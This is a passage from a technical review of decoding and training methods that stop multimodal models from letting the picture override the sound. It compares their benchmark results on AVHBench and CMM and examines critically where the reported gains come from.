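Let $z_{\text{full}}$ be a token's logit when the model receives the whole clip, and $z_{\text{deg}}$ its logit when one stream is masked, distorted or missing. The adjusted logit is

$$z_{\text{adj}} = (1 + \alpha)\, z_{\text{full}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{deg}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The table works through an invented example for the question "Is the dog barking?", with the audio masked and $\alpha = 1$.

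| Answer | Full clip | Audio masked | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.4 = 1.6 |
| No | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.6 = 2.4 |

The audio cut the lead of "yes" over "no" from 1.8 to 0.5, which wasn't enough to change the answer. The adjustment doubles that cut, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

The formula can't tell why "yes" was ahead. Suppose the lead is a simple sum of a default preference $d$, the effect of the picture $p$ and the effect of the sound $s$. Masking the audio removes $s$, so the adjusted lead is

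$$(1+\alpha)(d + p + s) - \alpha(d + p) = d + p + (1+\alpha)s$$

In the example, $d + p = 1.8$ and $s = -1.3$, which gives −0.8. The answer would change in the same way whether the 1.8 came from a dog on the screen or from a tendency to answer "yes". If the model never encoded the sound, $s$ is zero and changing $\alpha$ has no effect. Effects in real models don't add up this neatly, but the sum is useful for comparing the methods.

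### Weighting the streams

Contrastive decoding was already in use for models that take images and text. Jung, Jang and Chung (2025), in *AVCD*, extended it to sound. Their method finds the input that receives the most attention (text, video or audio) and masks the most-attended half of the tokens in the other two. If text comes first and the method uses the same strength for both streams, the result is

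$$z_{\text{AVCD}} = (2 + 2\alpha)\, z_{\text{full}} + z_{\text{audio}} + z_{\text{video}} - 2\alpha\, z_{\text{text}}$$

where the subscripts show which input remains besides the question. Text did come first in all 200 audio-visual samples that the researchers examined, with about 70% of the attention, so the choice of what to mask was always the same.

If masking removed a stream's effect completely, the adjusted lead would be $4d + (3 + 2\alpha)(p + s)$. AVCD therefore strengthens picture and sound equally relative to the default preference, even when the question is about sound.

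Chung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, addressed this in January 2026. They first ask the model whether it needs audio, video or both to answer the question, and turn its logits for those three words into weights $w_a$, $w_v$ and $w_b$. With these weights and a strength $\gamma$, the adjusted lead in the simple sum becomes

$$4d + \big(3 + \gamma(w_b + w_v)\big)p + \big(3 + \gamma(w_b + w_a)\big)s$$

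For "Can you hear seagulls?", the model assigned weights of 0.53 to audio, 0.22 to video and 0.25 to both. With $\gamma = 2.5$, the value the researchers chose, the multiplier is slightly higher for the sound (4.95) than for the picture (4.18). If the model had put all the weight on audio, the multipliers would have been 5.5 for the sound and 3 for the picture.

### Responding to conflict

*CAD*, from September 2026, starts from MAD's weights but also checks whether the streams disagree. A model may need both streams to find the answer, so disagreement doesn't by itself show that something went wrong. In a test on 800 questions from CMM, Qwen2.5-Omni, given both streams, wrongly answered 4.5% of those it could answer from either stream alone and correctly answered 8.7% of those it couldn't answer from either one.

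CAD therefore calculates two numbers. The first measures how far apart the audio-only and video-only predictions are, and how far the joint prediction is from a mixture of them. The second depends on which answers agree. If audio and video each give "no" separately but "yes" together, CAD shifts weight from the joint prediction to the separate ones. If the joint answer follows the video, CAD shifts weight only when the audio-only answer is more decisive or more relevant to the question. When the model rates only one stream as relevant, the first number falls to zero and CAD gives the same result as MAD.

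In October 2026, Ra, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation*, introduced RED. The model reads the question without the clip and classifies what it requires: audio, video, both, a comparison of the two, or neither. For a question about sound, RED scores each possible token $w$ as

$$\log p(w \mid \text{audio, video}) + \big[\log p(w \mid \text{audio}) - \log p(w \mid \text{question only})\big]$$

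The bracketed term is the effect of the sound without the picture. In the simple sum, RED is the same as contrastive decoding with $\alpha = 1$. The two differ when the picture weakens the effect of the sound, because RED measures that effect without the picture. For a comparison, RED instead adds the part of the joint effect that the separate effects of audio and video don't explain. It also subtracts each answer's average score over 100 unlabeled questions from the same benchmark, which reduces any general preference for "yes" or "no".

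CaRe, the method that Mi and colleagues published the same month, changes hidden states instead of logits. It runs the model on both streams and on the one the question requires. If the answers agree, it does nothing. If they differ, it moves the state of the last prompt token toward the single-stream version in each of the final three layers:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{joint}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{single}} - h_{\text{joint}})$$

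With $\alpha = 0.5$, the new state is halfway between the two. On CMM, Qwen2.5-Omni's answers differed on 167 of 800 questions. Applying the change to nearly all questions gave the same accuracy.

### Contrasting the timing

These methods ask which stream should decide the answer. Jeong and colleagues, who found that OmniVinci often kept its old answer when they shifted the soundtrack, designed a method for questions about timing in November 2026. It divides the clip into 30-second windows and swaps the two halves of each window in the audio, in the video, or in both. The adjusted logit is

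$$z_{\text{adj}} = z + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,(z - z_A - z_V + z_{AV})$$

where the subscripts show what was shifted. Shifting only one stream breaks the match between sound and picture, but it also changes the order of events within that stream. Shifting both changes the order and keeps the match, so adding $z_{AV}$ back helps cancel the effect of the order. The term in parentheses has the same form as the interaction in Ma and Lin's two-by-two test, except that here it changes the answer instead of measuring an influence.

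On DAVE's questions about which action accompanies a sound, OmniVinci's accuracy rose from 44.3% to 49.8%, and video-SALMONN 2+'s rose by 3 points. Jeong and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by average accuracy on the same three benchmarks they report, so the gains may be slightly too high. They did not test the method on *AVHBench* or CMM.

### One model, four baselines

Four of the papers tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni on the same two sets of questions. The table shows accuracy on the *AVHBench* questions about sounds and on the CMM category in which the picture suggests a sound.

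| Test and source | Unmodified (%) | AVCD (%) | MAD (%) | New method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AVHBench*, Chung and colleagues | 73.0 | 75.8 | 78.7 | – |
| *AVHBench*, *CAD* | 75.7 | 75.6 | 79.4 | CAD 83.2 |
| *AVHBench*, Ra and colleagues | 73.4 | 76.4 | 78.8 | RED 85.5 |
| *AVHBench*, Mi and colleagues | 67.6 | 77.9 | 79.0 | CaRe 80.9 |
| CMM, Chung and colleagues | 64.5 | 66.3 | 76.8 | – |
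| CMM, *CAD* | 69.5 | 66.3 | 77.3 | CAD 83.3 |
| CMM, Ra and colleagues | 69.5 | 69.5 | 77.0 | RED 86.0 |
| CMM, Mi and colleagues | 69.3 | 67.8 | 69.5 | CaRe 82.0 |

On *AVHBench*, the four scores for MAD are within a point of one another, but those for the unmodified model differ by up to 8 points. MAD therefore appears to add 4 points in one paper and 11 in another, so comparing final scores is safer than comparing gains.

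CaRe's gain of 13 points on *AVHBench* is especially doubtful, because it doesn't fit another result in the same paper. CaRe acts only when the joint answer differs from the single-stream one. When the two differed on questions about sounds, the single-stream answer was right 54% of the time. Since the only options were "yes" and "no", the joint answer must have been right the other 46% of the time. CaRe raised this to 63%, a gain of 17 points. For that to add 13 points overall, such conflicts would have to make up about three-quarters of the questions. The final score could then be at most 72%, even if every other answer was correct, but the paper reports 81%. Perhaps the researchers scored the unmodified model's answers differently.

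The CaRe paper's baseline score on CMM agrees with those in two of the other papers, but its score for MAD is 7 to 8 points lower than elsewhere. This makes CaRe's lead over MAD look larger than it probably is. Overall CMM scores also aren't directly comparable across papers, because the papers average over different categories. The unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni scores about 71% when averaged over two categories, 73% over three and 82% over all six.

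AVCD has the weakest record. Jung and colleagues reported that it raised VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on *AVHBench* from 78.0% to 82.0%. All their scores on this benchmark are multiples of 1/205, so they probably used only 205 of its questions. The gain would then be eight more correct answers. *CAD* reports that AVCD lowered VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on the questions about sounds and sights from 76.6% to 73.6%. Two other models also lost accuracy, and a fourth stayed the same. This makes sense if AVCD strengthens audio and video equally, because the misleading picture then gains as much influence as the sound.

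### Better use of the sound, or fewer "yes" answers?

A method can score higher on these benchmarks just by making a model say "yes" less often. Accuracy and F1 together show how much that happened. On a balanced set, the share of present sounds that a model confirms is

$$r = \frac{F_1\,(1 - \text{accuracy})}{1 - F_1}$$

and the share of absent sounds that it reports is $r + 1 - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$. For the *AVHBench* questions about sounds, the figures of Mi and colleagues imply that the unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni confirmed 99% of the present sounds and reported 64% of the absent ones. With CaRe, these shares were about 95% and 33%. Much of this gain may come from undoing a strong preference for "yes". On the CMM category, false reports fell from about 57% to 31% while the model still confirmed about 95% of the present sounds. A model that had only become more reluctant to say "yes"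 would have missed more of them.

In a test of MAD, Chung and colleagues gave audio, video and the two combined the same weight regardless of the question. This raised VideoLLaMA2's score on three CMM categories from 73.5% to 79.4%, compared with 81.3% for full MAD. Equal weights strengthen picture and sound to the same degree, so about three-quarters of the gain didn't depend on knowing which stream the question was about. That portion may have come from outweighing preferences that the question's wording creates. In a similar test on *AVHBench*, equal weights achieved only about a third of MAD's gain for Qwen2.5-Omni.

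Ra and colleagues provide the best evidence that a decoding method can make a model use the sound more. They replaced the audio in *AVHBench* clips so that the correct answer changed, and counted a pair as solved only if the model answered correctly both before and after, so a model that always says "yes" solves none. Their decoding method, RED, raised the share of solved pairs from 28% to 58%, averaged over three models. They also replaced the picture, which should not affect answers to questions about sound, and RED reduced the share of answers that changed from 26% to 9%.

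A general preference still explains part of RED's gain. On CMM, RED raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3% without subtracting the average scores, and to 89.2% with the subtraction. The extra 1.9 points came almost entirely from moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no", since the subtraction hardly changed how well the scores separated correct from incorrect answers.

A simpler method provides much of RED's benefit on these two benchmarks. Giving Qwen2.5-Omni only the stream or streams that each question required raised accuracy to 81.7% on *AVHBench* and 88.3% on CMM, compared with 81.9% and 89.2% for RED. The model could evidently recognize many of the sounds that it got wrong when the picture was present, which supports the view that the picture overrides encoded sounds. The result doesn't show where in the network this happens. CaRe works best in the last three layers, but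 by then the single-stream state may already contain the answer, so copying part of it could help even if the interference began much earlier.

These methods have nothing to strengthen when a model has no usable evidence. In *SVHalluc*, Ra and colleagues asked VideoLLaMA2 whether speech matched the video. Seven earlier decoding methods left its accuracy at 50%, and RED raised it only to 51.4%. Mi and colleagues also expect CaRe to be less effective when the relevant evidence is weakly encoded.

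### Time and ordinary questions

Each extra run takes time. Ra and colleagues measured how long three models took to produce the first token of an answer. On average, RED took 1.5 times as long as the unmodified model and MAD 2.6 times as long. AVCD ranged from 1.2 to 5.7 times, depending on the model and benchmark. Mi and colleagues timed whole answers from Qwen2.5-Omni, which averaged 4.8 seconds with AVCD, 6.7 with CaRe and 16.6 with MAD. A few very slow cases raised MAD's average, and its median was 8.8 seconds. Chung and colleagues found that AVCD was slower than MAD on the same model, at 9.5 seconds per token compared with 6.7, so the ranking depends on the implementation.

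Contrastive methods run the model several times for every new token, which adds up in longer answers, while CaRe changes only how the model processes the prompt. AVCD saves time by skipping the adjustment when the model is confident, although Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave confident hallucinations uncorrected.

The effect on ordinary questions is usually small and not always positive. CaRe raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 61.5% to 61.8% on Daily-Omni, a set of general questions about everyday videos. RED raised the same model's accuracy on MUSIC-AVQA by 2.6 points. On a harder subset that excludes questions GPT-4o could answer from one frame, RED raised accuracy by 8.6 points to 40.5%. Using only the required stream gave 37.0% on that subset, so keeping both streams had a clearer benefit there. Jeong and colleagues also applied earlier methods to OmniVinci on Daily-Omni,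 and its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.6% with AVCD, 59.7% with MAD and 59.5% with CAD. Their own method raised it by 2.2 points.

Accuracy can drop more on questions that require comparing audio with video. The smaller Qwen2.5-Omni correctly judged whether speech matched the video in 74.5% of the *SVHalluc* clips. Its accuracy fell to 65.3% with RED and 59.2% with MAD, perhaps because both methods can strengthen a single stream when the model needs to compare the two.

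There is less evidence about open descriptions, where a model has to name a sound instead of accepting or rejecting one. Chung and colleagues give two examples. For a video of metal ducks on a shooting range, the unmodified VideoLLaMA2 reported quacking, but with MAD it correctly reported gunfire. In the other video, a motorcycle stands with its engine off while someone mows grass nearby, and Qwen2.5-Omni described a revving engine. With MAD, it no longer mentioned an engine, but it wrote that it couldn't tell what the sound was and so still failed to identify the mower.

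## Training on clips whose sound and picture disagree

Unlike decoding methods, training on clips whose sound and picture disagree changes the model's weights. It also tests one explanation of the error, which is that the model can recognize the sound but its earlier training never required it to, because in ordinary clips the visible source is enough to name the sound. If a few thousand conflicting examples are enough to make the model answer from the audio, this explanation is probably right. The evidence is weaker if the new training also improved the model's audio recognition or just made it answer "no" more often, so the most informative studies compare conflicting examples with other training of the same model.

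### An early attempt with Video-LLaMA

In 2024, Kim and colleagues tried to improve Video-LLaMA, which had answered "yes" to nearly every question in *AVHBench*. They used the benchmark's pipeline to generate 87,624 questions about 10,327 videos, and did not have people check the results. They then trained a LoRA adapter on these questions, which is a small set of added weights that adjusts a model while its original weights stay fixed. Because Video-LLaMA had never been trained on audio, they also used captioned recordings to train the layers that connect its audio encoder to the language model.

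| Accuracy (%) | Questions about sounds | Questions about sights | Do sound and picture match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Audio connection only | 58.1 | 52.8 | 51.3 |
| Benchmark-style questions only | 76.6 | 79.1 | 50.8 |
| Both | 77.3 | 83.9 | 55.6 |

When the final model received only the relevant stream, it scored 81.1% on sounds and 85.2% on sights. Adding the other stream still lowered those scores by about 4 points and 1 point, respectively. Accuracy on matching questions hardly improved, although the pipeline generates those too. A model can answer questions about sounds or sights by ignoring one stream, but it has to compare both to judge whether they match.

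We can learn little from this experiment about whether the original model had an unused ability, because Video-LLaMA could barely use audio before the training. On AVinstruct, a separate set of questions about videos with sound, the full training raised multiple-choice accuracy from 43.6% to 57.8%. The audio connection alone raised it to 52.6% and the benchmark-style questions alone to 44.2%, so most of the gain on AVinstruct came from better use of audio.

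### How preference optimization works

Several later studies use preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses so that it favors the better one. The common method, DPO, compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point. For an input $c$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid c)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid c)}\right]\right)$$

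where $p$ is the probability under the model in training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the frozen copy. The bracket measures how much more the training has raised the preferred response than the rejected one. It starts at zero, and the loss falls as it grows. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

On natural clips, DPO has the same weakness as a reward for correct answers, because a model can learn to prefer a response that mentions barking just from seeing a dog. Baid and colleagues raised this objection to ordinary DPO in April 2026 and proposed audio-contrastive preference optimization (ACPO), which uses swapped soundtracks. *OmniDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier added noise to the sound or picture. *MoD-DPO* (Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani, 2026) corrupts one stream at a time and treats that stream differently depending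 on the question.

| Pairs | What stays the same | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACPO, by response | Clip with swapped sound, request to describe the sound | Description of the sound | Description of the picture |
| ACPO, by input | Picture and a description of the original clip | Original sound | Another clip's sound |
| OmniDPO, by response | Intact clip | Answer written with a description of the sound | Answer written from the picture alone |
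| OmniDPO, by input | Answer | Clean sound and picture | Noise added to one of them |
| MoD-DPO | Clip and a question about one stream | Answer based on that stream | Answer based on the other stream |

### What the three methods gained

Baid and colleagues had GPT-5 split the captions of 5,000 clips from the VALOR collection into separate descriptions of the sound and the picture. They mixed their swapped pairs with pairs like those used in OmniDPO, at a ratio of 60 to 40. In VideoLLaMA2, they trained only the projection layer that passes sound into the language model. Accuracy on the *AVHBench* sound questions rose from 74.0% to 79.9%.

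Precision and recall show that the model reported about 23% of absent sounds, down from 40%, but missed about 17% of real ones, up from 12%. Some of the gain therefore came from a greater tendency to answer "no". That tendency explains the results less well on the CMM questions with a misleading picture, where the model rejected 82.0% of absent sounds, up from 64.5%, and still confirmed 80.5% of present ones, down from 82.0%.

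The encoders and the language model stayed frozen, so the audio encoder's output must already have contained the information behind these gains, and the language model must already have been able to use it. At least part of the problem was therefore where sound enters the language model. This is compatible with the picture overriding the sound in later layers, since a clearer audio signal at the input would be harder to override.

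When Baid and colleagues trained only on pairs that contrast two responses, the version without swapped sound had the lowest accuracy. Training only on pairs that contrast two soundtracks made the model worse than before at questions about what was visible. The researchers suspect that it had come to rely too much on sound.

OmniDPO improved Qwen2.5-Omni without using swaps. Chen and colleagues built 9,141 preference pairs from 1,076 videos. On the *AVHBench* questions about sounds, the model's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 77.5%. Its false reports of sounds fell from about 64% to 40%, while its misses rose from 1% to 5%. On the questions about sights, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 84.4%, but misses nearly doubled, from 11% to 21%, so the model's greater tendency to answer "no" explains more of this gain.

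Most of the improvement on sounds came from the pairs with noisy audio. The model reached 76.7% when trained with noisy audio but not noisy video, and 66.3% with noisy video but not noisy audio. Ordinary DPO, which uses only the pairs of responses, gave 68.7%. The noise was less useful against misleading pictures in CMM, where OmniDPO rejected 63.5% of absent sounds and ordinary DPO 66.0%. This is probably because, as Baid and colleagues suggest, a noisy bark doesn't contradict the dog on the screen.

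OmniDPO also trains the model to lose confidence when either stream becomes noisy, whichever one the question is about. Chaubey and colleagues make this depend on the question. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers for the intact clip, $p_{\text{irr}}$ its distribution when the irrelevant stream is corrupted, and $p_{\text{rel}}$ its distribution when the relevant one is. Besides the usual preference for the better response, training maximizes

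$$-\beta_{\text{inv}}\, D(p \,\|\, p_{\text{irr}}) + \beta_{\text{sens}}\, D(p \,\|\, p_{\text{rel}})$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The first term discourages changes caused by the irrelevant stream, and the second encourages changes caused by the relevant one. Chaubey and colleagues give the first term less weight, because the other stream can sometimes help, as when barking confirms that a blurred shape is a dog. Their full version, MoD-DPO++, also penalizes responses that a language model would find likely from the question alone.

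They trained on about 18,100 examples from 10,800 videos. Ma and Lin collected published results for Qwen2.5-Omni, in which MoD-DPO++ raised accuracy on the *AVHBench* sound questions from 77.4% to 83.4% and ACPO raised it from 66.7% to 69.3%. The starting scores differ by nearly 11 points for the same model, so the gains are a poor basis for ranking the methods.

Baid and colleagues compared ACPO and OmniDPO more fairly by training VideoLLaMA2 with each method in the same setup. ACPO scored 79.9%, their version of OmniDPO 78.4%, supervised training on captions 76.2% and ordinary DPO 76.0%. The caption training contained no conflicts between sound and picture but still gained 2 points, so not every gain in these studies comes from such conflicts.

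### Teaching a model to notice shifted sound

Qwen3-Omni had described nearly every shifted clip in THUD as synchronized. To change this, Wen and colleagues used each accident video twice. With the original soundtrack, the preferred response described sound and picture as synchronized, and the rejected one described a shift. With the shifted soundtrack, they swapped the two responses. A model that always favored "synchronized" would get half of these pairs wrong.

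Training began with supervised examples and continued with DPO on about 10,000 pairs, which also included descriptions of ordinary videos and questions about them. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with a version that received only supervised training on a similar mixture. The last four columns are general tests of video understanding, two of them with sound.

| Accuracy (%) | THUD timing | VGGSync | Video-MME | LVBench | WorldSense | Daily-Omni |
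|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-Omni | 34.3 | 36.8 | 69.2 | 49.1 | 50.3 | 68.2 |
| Supervised mixture only | 76.1 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 66.9 |
| Final recipe | 83.1 | 56.4 | 70.1 | 52.1 | 50.3 | 67.9 |

The final model did better on large offsets than on small ones, which would not happen if it had only learned a new default answer. Most of the gain on THUD's own clips came in the first round of supervised training, which brought accuracy to 73.9%.

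Wen and colleagues credit DPO with preserving the model's general abilities, because supervised training on the data mixture lowered its Video-MME score by 25 points. But their DPO runs started from a different supervised model, trained only on synchronization data, and they don't report that model's general scores. DPO may have restored abilities lost in that first round of training, or the first round may have done little harm.

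Training on timing barely helped with muted or swapped sound. Further training on a small number of supervised examples of those two edits produced a model that ranked first among those tested on swapped clips and second on muted ones. Its average over the three edits was 28 points above the original model's. The general scores in the table are from before this last step, so they don't show whether the extra training reduced general performance.

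Wen and colleagues conclude that failures on timing, silence and the source of a sound are separate. This is plausible because a model can detect silence from the audio alone but has to compare two streams to detect a shift in timing. However, only the prompt about timing mentioned a possible mismatch. A model could have learned to check the sound when asked about it without learning to report a mismatch unprompted.

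### Labels that follow the question

Ma and Lin turned their two-by-two test into a training method called DMC-Repair. They take two real samples, pair each image with each sound, and label each of the four combinations with the answer that the designated stream supports. The labels for the cello and trumpet example are as follows.

| Image | Audio | Is there a cello sound? | Is there a cello in the picture? |
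|---|---|---|---|
| Cellist | Cello | Yes | Yes |
| Cellist | Trumpet | No | Yes |
| Trumpeter | Cello | Yes | No |
| Trumpeter | Trumpet | No | No |

For the question about sound, each image appears once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", so the image doesn't predict the answer. Whether the sound and image match doesn't predict it either, because each answer has one matched and one mismatched combination. Only the audio predicts the answer to this question, and only the image predicts the answer to the question about the picture, so a model that learned to always rely on sound would fail on the latter. When a question requires both streams, Ma and Lin keep only the two original samples, because the mixed ones have no known answer.

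If $s$ is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, the loss for each combination is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - (s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{other}})\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the correct answer leads by 1, which for a one-word answer is a margin of 1 in the two-by-two test. It applies only to the answer, not to the description or reasoning that the model writes first.

The training set contained 6,176 combinations made from MUSIC-AVQA and shared no questions or media with the test. On 128 held-out questions about sound, training lowered the Shortcut Index from 0.559 to 0.224 and raised the audio-following rate by 13.7 points, from about 43% to 57%. Further training with rewards raised that rate by another 9 points, but the model still failed to follow the audio on about a third of the mismatched clips.

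On questions about the picture, the index moved toward its ideal value of 1 and the effect of the audio fell almost to zero. The model had therefore learned to use the question. On sound questions in the development set, the average image effect fell from 1.05 to about 0.07. The index stayed well above zero because the image still shifted individual answers in both directions, and those shifts cancel out in the average but not in the index.

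### Which part of the training mattered

Ma and Lin repeated the training, changing one component each time. The table shows results on the held-out sound questions for versions trained with LoRA adapters. The last three columns give the percentage of written answers to 510 mismatched clips.

| Training examples | Shortcut Index | Followed the audio | Followed the image | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
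| No repair | 0.56 | 42.8 | 56.6 | 0.6 |
| All four combinations | 0.21 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 8.2 |
| Swaps in one direction only | 0.28 | 45.1 | 36.9 | 18.0 |
| One stream removed instead of swapped | 0.40 | 43.8 | 41.6 | 14.6 |
| Mismatched clips labeled as mismatches | 0.42 | 33.6 | 29.9 | 36.5 |

Many of the unusable answers were badly formatted, which makes some versions look worse than they are. With those answers excluded, the full method followed the audio in 67% of cases, and the three alternatives did so in 51–55%. Removing a stream works less well than replacing it, presumably because a missing picture never suggests the wrong answer.

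As another control, Ma and Lin trained a model only on the original samples, whose sound and picture agree. The index fell about a third as much as it did when training included conflicting clips. The audio-following rate did not improve (it was 43.1% before training and 38.5% after, a difference within the margin of error). Evidently, more practice on questions about instruments was not enough without the conflicting clips.

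Better audio perception may have contributed to the full method's success, since accuracy on the original samples rose from 64% to 72%. But in MiniCPM-o 2.6, the same training cut the image effect by about nine-tenths and the audio effect by a fifth, so the model's answers depended less on the picture without depending more on the sound. This favors the view that the model already had usable information about the sound but had learned to let the picture influence its answers.

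Conflicting examples work better in some kinds of training than in others. When Ma and Lin added their combinations to the reward-training data, the index fell by only 0.021, less than a tenth of the repair's effect. Those runs also included other data, so the conflicting clips may have been too few. The reward also judges a whole written response, whereas the repair acts directly on the choice between the two answers.

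### Category labels and an audio-only reference

Chen and colleagues, who built MMA-Bench, used a simpler form of conflict training. They expanded 1,207 AudioSet clips into 13,277 matched and mismatched examples and trained Qwen2.5-Omni to name the category of the sound or the picture, depending on the question. According to Ma and Lin, this raised the model's accuracy on the *AVHBench* sound questions from 71.7% to 79.9%. Qwen2.5-Omni had also helped select the training clips by checking that their sounds were clear, so it may have recognized many of the sounds before training, although it also had the picture during that check.

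Ye and colleagues, who muted single instruments in ensemble videos, used a different method in 2025, called RL-CoMM. A separate model that receives only the audio writes out its reasoning about the sound. Training rewards a version of Qwen2.5-Omni for reasoning steps that agree with this reference, and a second stage reduces uncertainty in the final answer. They report accuracy gains of 10–30% over the starting model. The reference model can't infer a sound from the picture, but on a natural clip the model being trained can still earn the reward by guessing the sound that way.

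### Should a model flag the mismatch or answer the question?

The training methods differ in what they teach a model to do with a conflicting clip. Wen and colleagues teach it to report that the sound and picture don't belong together, while Ma and Lin teach it to ignore the conflict and answer from the stream named in the question.

The version trained on mismatch labels shows a risk of the first approach. When it was asked whether there was a cello sound, about a third of its answers to mismatched clips reported a mismatch instead of answering the question. Its index also stayed at 0.42. A mismatch label depends equally on sound and picture, so it doesn't train the model to disregard the picture.

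However, the design of this comparison favors Ma and Lin's method, because they score only the answer to the question about sound. Their control also replaced that answer with a verdict, which Wen and colleagues' preferred responses don't do. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the picture shows an optics demonstration while the soundtrack explains how to use a centrifuge. The preferred response names both and then points out the conflict, so it would also answer a question about the sound.

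The more useful behavior depends on the request. Someone who asks whether an alarm is sounding needs an answer, while someone checking footage for tampering needs to know about a mismatch. Flagging every mismatch would also be a nuisance with dubbed or edited videos.

Training a model to use the right stream doesn't reliably teach it to compare sound and picture. In the results Ma and Lin collected, MMA-Bench's training left accuracy on the *AVHBench* matching questions unchanged, while MoD-DPO++ raised it by 15 points. DMC-Repair raised it by 7 points, to about 63%, without training on any matching questions. A model meant to do both tasks probably needs examples of both, with requests that make clear which task the user wants.

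### New clips, familiar questions

The meaning of a higher score on *AVHBench* depends on the training data. Kim and colleagues trained Video-LLaMA on clips from the same two collections as the test, with questions from the same pipeline, so part of their large gain could come from learning the benchmark's question wording and labeling patterns. ACPO's training clips also come from VALOR, one of those two collections, although its pairs contain descriptions instead of yes-or-no questions. OmniDPO used videos from a different collection, MSR-VTT, so its gain is better evidence of transfer.

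The gain in timing was much smaller on unfamiliar clips. THUD's recipe added 49 points on accident videos like those in its training data and 20 points on VGGSync. All the DPO versions scored between 55.4% and 56.6% on VGGSync, so the choice of preference data made little difference there. Pairs of original and shifted clips did no better than pairs built from the model's own mistakes.

DMC-Repair had a stricter test, because Ma and Lin fixed the models and the criteria for success before running it. After training only on music, the model answered AVQA questions about whether an everyday object was the main source of sound. The image effect fell by 62%, while the audio effect hardly changed. On 160 mismatched clips, the audio-following rate rose from 44% to 63%. The model had evidently learned more than facts about instruments, but the test again used yes-or-no questions about still images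 with sound.

On the *AVHBench* sound questions, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 67.7% after the repair and to 73.2% after further reward training. Most of the gain came from recognizing more of the audible objects, 75% at the end compared with 49% before training. The same figures imply that the model wrongly reported hearing about 25% of the silent objects at first and 29% at the end. The final accuracy was below the 77.4% that Chaubey and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Omni before they trained it. Ma and Lin started from a modified version of the model that said "yes" too rarely, so their result doesn't show what the repair would do for a model that says it too often.

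Scores on general tests are some evidence that the training did not simply teach models to ignore the picture. The repaired model scored 61.3% on IntentBench, a test of reasoning about videos with sound, up from 60.6% before the training. Chaubey and colleagues report gains on Daily-Omni and on separate tests of video and audio. But natural clips rarely expose the shortcut, so steady scores on them are weak evidence that models have stopped using it.

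Open descriptions are closer to the original problem because the request doesn't suggest a particular sound. Baid and colleagues asked VideoLLaMA2 to describe the sound in 400 clips with swapped soundtracks. With ACPO, its score on CIDEr, which measures overlap in wording with reference captions, rose from 13.1 to 30.6, while its score for describing the picture stayed at 29.7. Gemini 2.5 wrote the reference captions, and a manual check of a tenth of them found that 95% were accurate. ACPO trains on descriptions of this kind, so the model had been trained on the format, though not on these clips. Very short sounds remained difficult, and in one example every trained version missed the clink of a coin behind speech.

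DMC-Repair, which trains only the final answer, had less effect on what the model wrote about the sound. The model was supposed to describe the audio before answering on *AVHBench*, but it left that description empty in nearly every response before the repair and in more than four out of five afterward.
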